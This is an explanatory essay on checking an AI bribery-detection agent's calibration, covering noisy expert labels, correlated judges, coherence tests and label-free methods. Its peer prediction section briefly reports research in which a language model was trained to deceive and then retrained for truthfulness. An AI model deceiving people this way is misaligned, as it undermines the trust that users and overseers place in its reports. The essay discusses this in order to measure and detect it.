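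Judging more files would make the 82 percent figure more precise, but it would not show whether the agent is calibrated and the panel errs one time in ten, or the agent is overconfident and the panel makes no errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that averaging several people's labels or taking a majority vote may not remove the bias either.

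If the company knows the panel's error rates, it can correct for them:

true share = (observed share − a) / (b − a)

where a is the chance that the panel labels an innocent file as wrongdoing and b is the chance that it recognizes a guilty one. In the example, (0.82 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9. The test now has to tell an observed 82 percent from the 74 percent that a true 80 would produce. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8, and luck moves shares more in this range, so the test needs about 171 files instead of 83.

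The correction is accurate only if the assumed error rates are. If the company assumed the panel was wrong 5 percent of the time when it was really wrong 10 percent of the time, the company would estimate the agent's true share at 86 percent. If it assumed 15 percent, it would estimate 96 percent.

Hanada and Futami estimate experts' error rates without knowing any true answers, from how often the experts agree. If one expert contradicts the other two far more often than they contradict each other, that expert is probably the least reliable. Three experts are enough if each does better than guessing, but the method relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the experts' mistakes are unrelated. The second is that, among files with the same true answer, an expert is as likely to err on one the agent rated at 90 percent as on one it rated at 30 percent. Bribery files probably violate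 the first assumption, because an honest consultancy that gave all its advice by telephone would look guilty to every expert.

Hanada and Futami adjusted existing models to match simulated error-prone labels on four datasets, using three methods. The models' calibration against the true labels got worse in 11 of the 12 combinations without the correction and improved in 11 with it. They also tried photographs labeled by real people, whose mistakes need not satisfy the assumptions. Adjusting the model to the raw labels cut its error against those labels from 2.8 to 0.5 percent but raised its error against the reference labels. A company that tuned its agent to match a panel could be misled in the same way.

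### Ten versions of one story

The formula also assumes that each file provides fresh evidence. Makers of invented cases often write one story and produce variants by changing the names, sums and dates. If the panel calls one version bribery, it will probably say the same about the others. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if versions of a story are no more alike than unrelated cases and 1 if they always get the same answer. With m versions of each story, the number of cases must grow by a factor called the design effect:

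design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten versions of each story and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the test needs about 307 cases from 31 stories instead of 83 unrelated cases. If the 83 cases were written from only eight or nine stories, they would provide about as much information as 22 unrelated ones. Adding versions soon adds little, because a story can never count as more than 1/ρ unrelated cases (3.3 here).

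Weak correlations also matter when the groups are large. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on math problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial machines, has thousands of questions, about 45 from each rule. Questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so the whole set gives about as much information as 130 independent questions, too few to distinguish three leading models.

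Real files can be near-copies too. One purchasing manager may have approved ten of the payments, or ten files may depend on the same legal question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions and computing the margin of error from both. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, accounting for the groups tripled the margin. A panel report should state how many managers and legal questions its files cover.

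### The bill

Suppose again that the agent rates one file in fifty at 90 percent and that five experts spend two hours each on every file they judge.

| Situation | Files rated 90% | Files the agent must read | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unrelated files | 83 | 4,150 | 830 |
| One label in ten wrong | 171 | 8,550 | 1,710 |
| Groups of ten similar files, correlation 0.3 | 307 | 15,350 | 3,070 |

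Even the first row requires just over four working weeks from each expert, not counting time on the lower-rated files that the company has to mix in.

Having one AI model judge each file several times would be cheap, but the repeated verdicts would add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

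A better way to save expert time is to use fewer experts per file. If each expert errs one time in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of five is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, so 83 files are nearly enough, and judging them takes 830 hours. With one expert per file, the test would need 171 files but only 342 hours. The company would have to know the experts' error rate, which it could estimate by giving some of the files to two more experts. Doing this for 50 files would bring the total to 542 hours. The agent would have to read about twice as many files, but its time costs much less than an expert's.

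### Expected calibration error

Testers often summarize calibration across all stated probabilities in one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share over all the groups, or bins, of similarly rated cases. The formula ignores the sign of each gap and weights it by the number of cases in the bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × | share with wrongdoing − average stated probability |

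In the first example, the agent's figures were wrong only for the 20 files, out of 100, that it rated at 90 percent. Of those 20, 12 involved bribery, which is 60 percent, or 30 points lower than the agent's figure. These files are a fifth of the total, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

An ECE of 0.06 is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated agent would often score about the same. By chance alone, its observed shares would miss the stated figures by an average of 3 points in the 60 files at 10 percent, 9 points in the 20 at 50 percent and 5 points in the 20 at 90 percent. The formula ignores the signs of these misses, so they don't cancel, and the expected ECE is 0.046. The result in the 90 percent group is much stronger evidence, because a calibrated agent would be right in 12 or fewer of those 20 files only about 4 times in 10,000.

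Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found by simulation that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias shrinks with more cases per bin, but wide bins can make the estimate too low. Suppose the agent gives 100 files a probability of 85 percent and another 100 a probability of 95 percent, and wrongdoing occurred in 95 of the first group and 85 of the second. In a bin from 80 to 100 percent, the average stated probability and the observed share are both 90 percent, so the ECE is zero although every stated probability is 10 points off. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases, which gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

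Luck affects checks on many subgroups even more. Dai and colleagues estimated multicalibration error, the largest calibration error among a list of groups, in two of their invented worlds. They used about 50 groups and ten bins, so the estimate was the worst result among several hundred combinations. Even for the true probabilities, which have an error of exactly zero, the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, though it shrank as the samples grew. A company that checks its agent by country, department and supplier type should therefore expect some apparent failure. It can estimate how large a failure to expect by chance by treating the agent's probabilities as correct, drawing random labels from them many times and computing the error each time.

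### When the graders disagree

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) shows how much a single figure can leave out. Three experts each judged whether students had met 2,100 criteria in conversations about math problems, and the majority verdict became the label. Small language models judged the same criteria and stated the probability that their judgments were right.

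| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decisions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts unanimous | 1,887 | 0.051 |
| Experts split two to one | 213 | 0.209 |
| All decisions | 2,100 | 0.042 |

The overall error is lower than the error in either part, which can happen only if the model was too cautious in one part and too confident in the other, so that the errors canceled within bins. Judging by the labels, it was probably too confident on the split decisions.

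But those labels are also the least reliable. Claude Haiku's average stated probability on the split decisions was 83 percent. If three in ten of the majority verdicts there were wrong, a perfectly calibrated 83 percent would be measured as 63 percent, a gap of about the size Burleigh measured. Burleigh also considers the model's uncertainty on these decisions at least partly appropriate. With only 213 such decisions, chance could also inflate the ECE. All 2,100 decisions come from four math problems, so the results may not apply to other problems, and are even less likely to apply to bribery.

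### What a validator can claim

The ECE is the wrong measure for a company with a 90 percent threshold. If one file in fifty is rated at 90 percent, a 30-point error in that group adds only 0.006 to the total. The validator, whoever tests the agent for the company, should spend most of the expert hours on files at or just above the threshold, and some on files just below it, where an overcautious agent would hold back justified reports.

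The test should also use a one-sided claim, such as "at least 80 percent of the files rated at 90 percent involve wrongdoing". The panel's 45 out of 50 barely supports that claim at the 95 percent level. Even 450 out of 500 would support only "at least 87 percent". The report should give this lower limit with the number of files, the number of independent groups and the assumed error rate of the labels.

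If the managers insist on proof that at least 90 percent of the reports are justified, an agent that is right exactly 90 percent of the time will almost never pass. The panel would have to find wrongdoing in at least 80 of 83 files, which would happen about 3 percent of the time. The company would have to raise the agent's threshold to 95 percent or more and test the files above that.

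## Checks that need no answers

Expert panels are slow and audits are expensive, so a company may want to test its agent without labels. A *label-free check* uses only the stated probabilities and the relations between them. It can sometimes prove that an agent's probabilities are wrong, but it can't prove that they are right.

Suppose the agent reads 100 supplier files and gives each a 90 percent probability of bribery. In one scenario, honest consultancies nearly always leave paperwork and 90 of the files involve bribery, so the agent is calibrated. In another, honest consultancies often give their advice by telephone and only 50 of the files do, so the agent's probabilities are 40 points too high. The files contain the same words in both scenarios, so the agent states the same probabilities. A check that uses only the files and the probabilities must therefore give the same result in both,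 and if it passes the agent in the first, it also passes it in the second. Only information from another source can rule out the second scenario.

Asking more models doesn't help, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show with a one-line proof. Let θ be the share of files with wrongdoing and p(u) the frequency of some pattern of yes and no answers, u, from any number of models asked any number of times. Let q₁(u) and q₀(u) be the frequencies of that pattern among guilty and innocent files. Then

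p(u) = (1 − θ) × q₀(u) + θ × q₁(u)

If the models say yes equally often for guilty and innocent files, q₀ and q₁ both equal p, and the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. We cannot rule this out from the answers alone, though nobody thinks AI models are that uninformative. Assuming that the yes rate is at least as high for guilty files as for innocent ones does not help, because the two rates could still be equal. A 95 percent confidence interval for θ that is valid in all these cases must therefore run from 0 to 100 percent at least 90 percent of the time.

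Estimates of a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data have the same limit. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), every estimation method depends on an assumption about how the new data differ from the old, and no method works under all such assumptions.

### Bribery cannot be likelier than wrongdoing

Bribery is a kind of wrongdoing, so an agent makes a mistake if it gives bribery a probability of 90 percent and any wrongdoing 85 percent. If it gives these numbers for each of 100 files, their differences from the true rates must add up to at least 5 points, whatever those rates are. Likewise, an agent that gives 90 percent to "this is bribery" and 25 percent to "this is not bribery" is off by at least 15 points in total. Testers call probabilities that obey such rules *coherent*.

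The error can be measured as the money the agent would lose by betting at its own stated probabilities. It would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the payments are bribery, and 25 cents for one worth a dollar if they aren't. The seller would collect $1.15 and pay out exactly one dollar, making 15 cents without knowing anything about the consultancy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind, known as arbitrage, to score AI forecasters before the outcomes are known. It also describes a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove the profit. Adjusting 90 and 25 to 78 and 22 would do that, but 78 percent could still be far from the true share.

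Testers should ask each question in a separate conversation, since a model that has just given a claim a probability of 90% can subtract that from 100 to get the probability of its denial. They should also ask more than one kind of question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied to each item, so the three probabilities should have added up to one. For Jev, the commercial decision model that was too sure of ambiguous support tickets, the sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded one for 159 of 160 items. For an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, it averaged 0.71. Jev did better on the simple test of a claim and its denial, so passing that test is weak evidence of coherence in general. When Jev chose among the three labels in a single question, its probabilities always added up to one, but they still differed by about 10 points from its separate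 answers after those were rescaled to add up to one.

A more demanding test breaks a question into parts. Suppose the agent says directly that bribery is 90 percent likely. In separate answers, it gives an 80 percent chance that the consultancy did no work, a 90 percent chance of bribery if no work was done, and a 20 percent chance of bribery if some was. By the law of total probability, the direct answer should equal 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, but it is 14 points higher.

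*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this test to seven models. In one type of question, a model read an inspection log and had to infer which of three faults a machine had. Potash built each question to have an exact correct probability, so the paper could measure accuracy separately from coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the probability a model gave directly and the probability implied by its answers about the parts. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more coherent.

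Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps stayed in the same direction across wordings of the same question, so asking again would not remove them.

In every model, the direct answer missed the correct probability by more when the gap was large, with errors 2.2 to 4.8 times the size of those when the gap was small. This is partly automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When Gemini's answers were far apart, the parts were usually closer to the truth, but for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer was better on average.

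### Coherent and wrong

A small gap is much less informative than a large one. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent of Potash's models, still missed the correct probability by an average of 0.34 in log-odds, or about 8 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent. The mistakes in its direct answer were consistent with the mistakes in the parts. Similarly, an accounting agent that wrongly believes honest consultancies always leave paperwork could use that belief in every answer and pass every coherence test.

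Some researchers have hoped that coherence could at least reveal what a model represents as true. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a signal inside the model that gives a claim and its denial opposite values. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can meet this condition. For example, a signal for whether the compliance officer would agree that an act is bribery can meet it, because an officer who agrees with the claim would reject its denial.

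Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this method and several others in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). On a set of public statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. No method did reliably well when nearly all the examples were of one kind, or when some questions had no objective answer. Supplier files may well have all these problems at once, because their tone can be more noticeable than their evidence, bribery is rare, and lawyers may dispute what counts as bribery.

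### When the average is too high

If an agent is calibrated, its average stated probability equals the base rate of wrongdoing. Wrongdoing is present in 10 percent of the files it rates 10 percent, 50 percent of those it rates 50 percent, and so on, so the sum of its stated probabilities equals the number of files with wrongdoing. If random audits put the base rate at 10 percent and the agent's average is 25 percent, either the agent is miscalibrated or the audit estimate is wrong.

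Chance is unlikely to explain the gap if the auditors checked enough files. If they found bribery in 20 of 200, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 15 percent, well below the agent's average of 25 percent. But the auditors may have missed some bribes. If they found only 40 percent of them, the true base rate is 25 percent, which matches the agent's average.

An audited base rate can also limit what share of the files rated at 90 percent could involve wrongdoing. Suppose the agent rates 150 of 1,000 files at 90 percent, and only 100 of the 1,000 involve bribery. Even if all 100 are in that group, they make up only 67 percent of it. If the agent rates only 20 files at 90 percent, the base rate sets no limit, because all 20 could be among the 100.

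A matching average is weak evidence of calibration because errors in different groups of files can cancel out, as they did between procurement and expense claims.

### A forecaster that always says 50

The audited base rate acts like a second forecaster that gives every file the same probability. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to any second forecaster. It defines two forecasters as *mutually calibrated* if both would be calibrated under the same possible set of outcomes.

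In one example, a forecaster gives half of a set of investments a 10 percent chance of doubling in value and the other half a 70 percent chance. A second forecaster, the reference, always says 50 percent and is known to be calibrated. The first forecaster's average is 40 percent, so it can't be calibrated too.

Kong and colleagues prove that when such a contradiction exists, meaning the two forecasters aren't mutually calibrated, some revision of the first one's probabilities improves its expected score under every set of outcomes for which the reference forecaster is calibrated. If the two are mutually calibrated, no revision has that guarantee.

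The revision is a *projection*, which moves the probabilities as little as possible to make them compatible with the reference. In the example, the two revised figures must average 50 percent, and the closest pair to 10 and 70 is 20 and 80. The Brier score falls by 0.01, whatever the true shares are. If they are really 30 and 70, the revision makes the first figure more accurate and the second less accurate, but the total squared error still falls. If the first forecaster had given 20 and 80, it would have passed the check, but it could still be 30 points off in each half, since a true share of 50 percent in both would also fit the reference.

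The experiments used three families of language models with 8 billion parameters. In each family, the reference was the *base model*, trained only to predict text. The forecaster to be corrected was the version later trained to follow instructions, which is usually more accurate but also more overconfident. The corrections reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 40 percent. These are the results on one set of multiple-choice exam questions:

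| Model family | ECE of the base model | ECE of the instruction-trained model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

The method did least well with LLaMA. An ordinary correction that used labels brought that model's error down to 0.036.

This check depends on the reference being calibrated, or nearly so. Kong and colleagues show that an imperfect reference still guarantees an improvement if its errors are small compared with the contradiction it exposes. They knew that their base models were good references because exam questions have answers, and they recommend the method only where earlier knowledge or a small labeled set supports the choice of reference. Nobody has tested whether a base model is calibrated for bribery. The base model learned from much the same text as the agent,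 so it may share the agent's mistakes. The audited base rate is a safer reference, though using it reduces the check to the simple comparison of averages.

### Inferring the truth from agreement

Several raters judging the same files give more information than one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate from medical records when the patient's true condition is unknown. The method starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority's answer for each patient. It estimates how often each observer departs from that guess, makes a new guess that gives more weight to the more reliable observers, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

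Models of this kind treat the truth as a hidden variable. Like Hanada and Futami's method, they usually assume *conditional independence*. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that, for animal diseases, this means the result of one test shouldn't change what we expect from the other once we know an animal's true status.

In 1980, Hui and Walter found that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which uses their method, lists two more assumptions: the disease must be more common in one population than in the other, and each test must work equally well in both. The method then has six equations for six unknowns. Each population supplies three independent figures, since the shares of the four possible pairs of results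 must add up to 100 percent. The unknowns are the two base rates and, for each test, the share of sick animals it detects and the share of healthy ones it clears.

Suppose two AI raters judge 1,000 files on consultancies and 1,000 on other suppliers.

| Verdicts | Consultancies | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say bribery | 325 | 73 |
| One rater says bribery | 250 | 194 |
| Neither does | 425 | 733 |

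If the two raters divide the "one rater" files equally, the method estimates that each rater recognizes 80 percent of guilty files and wrongly accuses 10 percent of innocent ones, and that the base rates are 50 percent for consultancies and 10 percent for the others. We can check the top left figure from these estimates. Both raters recognize 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the 500 guilty files, or 320, and both accuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the 500 innocent ones, or 5, for a total of 325.

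Now suppose that 40 percent of the firms that pay bribes are careful, and their files look exactly like those of honest firms. Then 833 of the consultancy files could involve bribery, of which 500 look guilty and 333 look honest. Among the other suppliers, 167 files could involve bribery, of which 100 look guilty. The raters' answers and every number in the table would be the same as before. The method would still report base rates of 50 and 10 percent when the true ones were 83 and 17, because it measures how many files look guilty to the raters.

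A company that used these inferred answers to score its agent would make the same mistake. An agent that also mistook careful bribers for honest firms would seem well calibrated.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that two medical tests can make correlated errors, for example because both measure the same substance in the blood or both miss mild cases. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but does much less damage than treating one imperfect test as infallible. Latent class models may therefore still be an improvement on trusting a single rater.

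### Nine judges wrong together

AI raters are unlikely to be conditionally independent, because developers train them on overlapping text and often with similar methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine AI judges 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

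More capable judges may share more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Ten judges based on small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among more accurate models.

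Choosing raters from different companies therefore offers limited protection against shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and small open models were only weakly correlated (0.07), so mixing the two gave more independent evidence. A majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was still slightly more accurate. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, which for bribery again requires finding labeled cases.

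A company can also check its raters without assuming that their mistakes are independent. If two raters disagree on 30 of 100 files, one of them must be wrong each time, so they can't each be right on 90. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses contradictions between classifiers in this way, but also assumes that agreement is a sign of being correct. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) makes no such assumption. It works out every set of error rates that could logically have produced the judges' answers, including those with shared mistakes. This can expose a bad pair of judges, but if both call every file bribery, they could both be always right, always wrong or anything in between.

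Knowing how accurate the raters are narrows the possibilities. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer examined 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 had labeled as toxic or harmless. Without any information about the models' accuracy, the share of toxic responses could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Adding a minimum accuracy rate for each model, measured against expert labels, narrowed the range to between 47 and 74 percent. The experts' figure was 65 percent. This method doesn't assume that the models' errors are independent, but the company would need some known cases of bribery to measure the same rates for its raters.

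### Are the combined answers calibrated?

Methods that combine raters' judgments usually produce a probability for each case, which a company might use as a soft label. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, used 39 sets of human judgments with known answers to test whether such probabilities are calibrated. Of two common methods, using the share of raters who voted for an answer as its probability was too cautious, with an average ECE of 0.12, and the Dawid–Skene model was too confident, with an average of 0.14.

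Vote shares tend to be too cautious. Suppose half of all files involve bribery, and ten independent raters are each right 70 percent of the time. If seven say bribery and three say no, the vote share is 70 percent, but the probability of bribery is about 97 percent. Three of the yes votes cancel the three no votes, and each of the remaining four multiplies the odds by 7/3.

Singer and colleagues prove that, under conditional independence, a method that does this calculation with the correct error rates is perfectly calibrated. If the raters share mistakes, the calculation counts one piece of evidence several times, which may be part of why Dawid–Skene is overconfident in practice. The pattern was similar for crowds of AI models, but Singer and colleagues had only two such datasets.

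Adjusting the Dawid–Skene probabilities cut their average error from 0.14 to 0.06, but the adjustment required known answers. A company without known answers would score its agent against overconfident labels, and might conclude that a calibrated agent should give probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

### Scoring reports against other reports

*Peer prediction* rewards a report for helping to predict what others report. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model's answer serves as the source and another's as the target. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source's score is

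ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If the accounting agent's report raises the expert's probability for a second agent's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. If the report doesn't change that probability, the score is zero. An agent that says 90 percent about every file would score zero, because the expert learns nothing from a report that never varies.

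Under certain assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium: no participant gains by lying if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher average reward. The original proof assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied group can approximately replace that requirement.

In experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters was first trained to deceive, then retrained using peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert was a model about 60 times smaller. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked much worse, and was less accurate than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

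This is useful evidence that a weak model can help catch a stronger one lying. But an agent can honestly report a mistaken belief, and if the other agents share it, all the agents' reports will predict each other well.

The scores are also a weak measure of calibration. If the agent always wrote 30 percent where it now writes 90, an expert who had learned this habit would get the same information from each report, so the agent's score would not change. Peer prediction is therefore closer to a test of discrimination. Qiu and colleagues use the scores only to rank answers or models.

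### Pseudo-labels and the missing innocent files

Calibration can be checked without labels in multiple testing, where scientists run thousands of statistical tests at once, for example on thousands of genes. Each test gives a *p-value*. A small p-value means that the result would be surprising if there were no real effect, but nobody finds out which effects are real. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (Wadekar and Soloff, June 2026) shows how to build substitute labels from the p-values themselves.

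Statisticians can estimate how many results are false alarms without knowing which ones, because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no effect. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tests have no real effect. About five of those should have p-values below 0.01. If 50 of the 1,000 p-values are that small, about 10 percent of them are false alarms. A method that gives these 50 results a 10 percent chance of being false alarms is therefore calibrated, even though nobody knows which ones are.

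Wadekar and Soloff use this reasoning to compute a *pseudo-label* for each test. They multiply the number of tests by the estimated share without an effect, then by the gap between the test's p-value and the next smaller one. In the example, the 50 gaps average 0.0002, so the average pseudo-label is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.1. One pseudo-label is very noisy, but averages over many of them approach the true share. Wadekar and Soloff found that a popular error measure, the q-value, can be badly miscalibrated on published results from psychology and neuroscience.

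For the accounting agent, the equivalent would be knowing how it rates honest firms. Suppose it rates 20 of 1,000 files at 90 percent, and we know it gives that rating to 0.2 percent of honest files. At most about two of the 20 should then be honest, so at least about 90 percent of the agent's accusations should be correct. But no theory predicts how often a language model will rate an honest consultancy's file as corrupt, and the rate could change with the country, the industry or the next version of the agent.

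A company could try to measure how often the agent gives honest files a 90 percent rating by testing it on files that auditors have thoroughly checked and cleared. This wouldn't require finding any bribes, but it would take many cleared files. If the agent gave the 90 percent rating to two of 1,000 honest files, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate would run from 0.02 to 0.7 percent. At the upper end, about seven of the agent's 20 reports could be false, and its 90 percent ratings would be right only about 64 percent of the time. The cleared files would also have to resemble the honest files that the agent normally reads, including those auditors find hardest to clear, from consultancies that gave all their advice by telephone.
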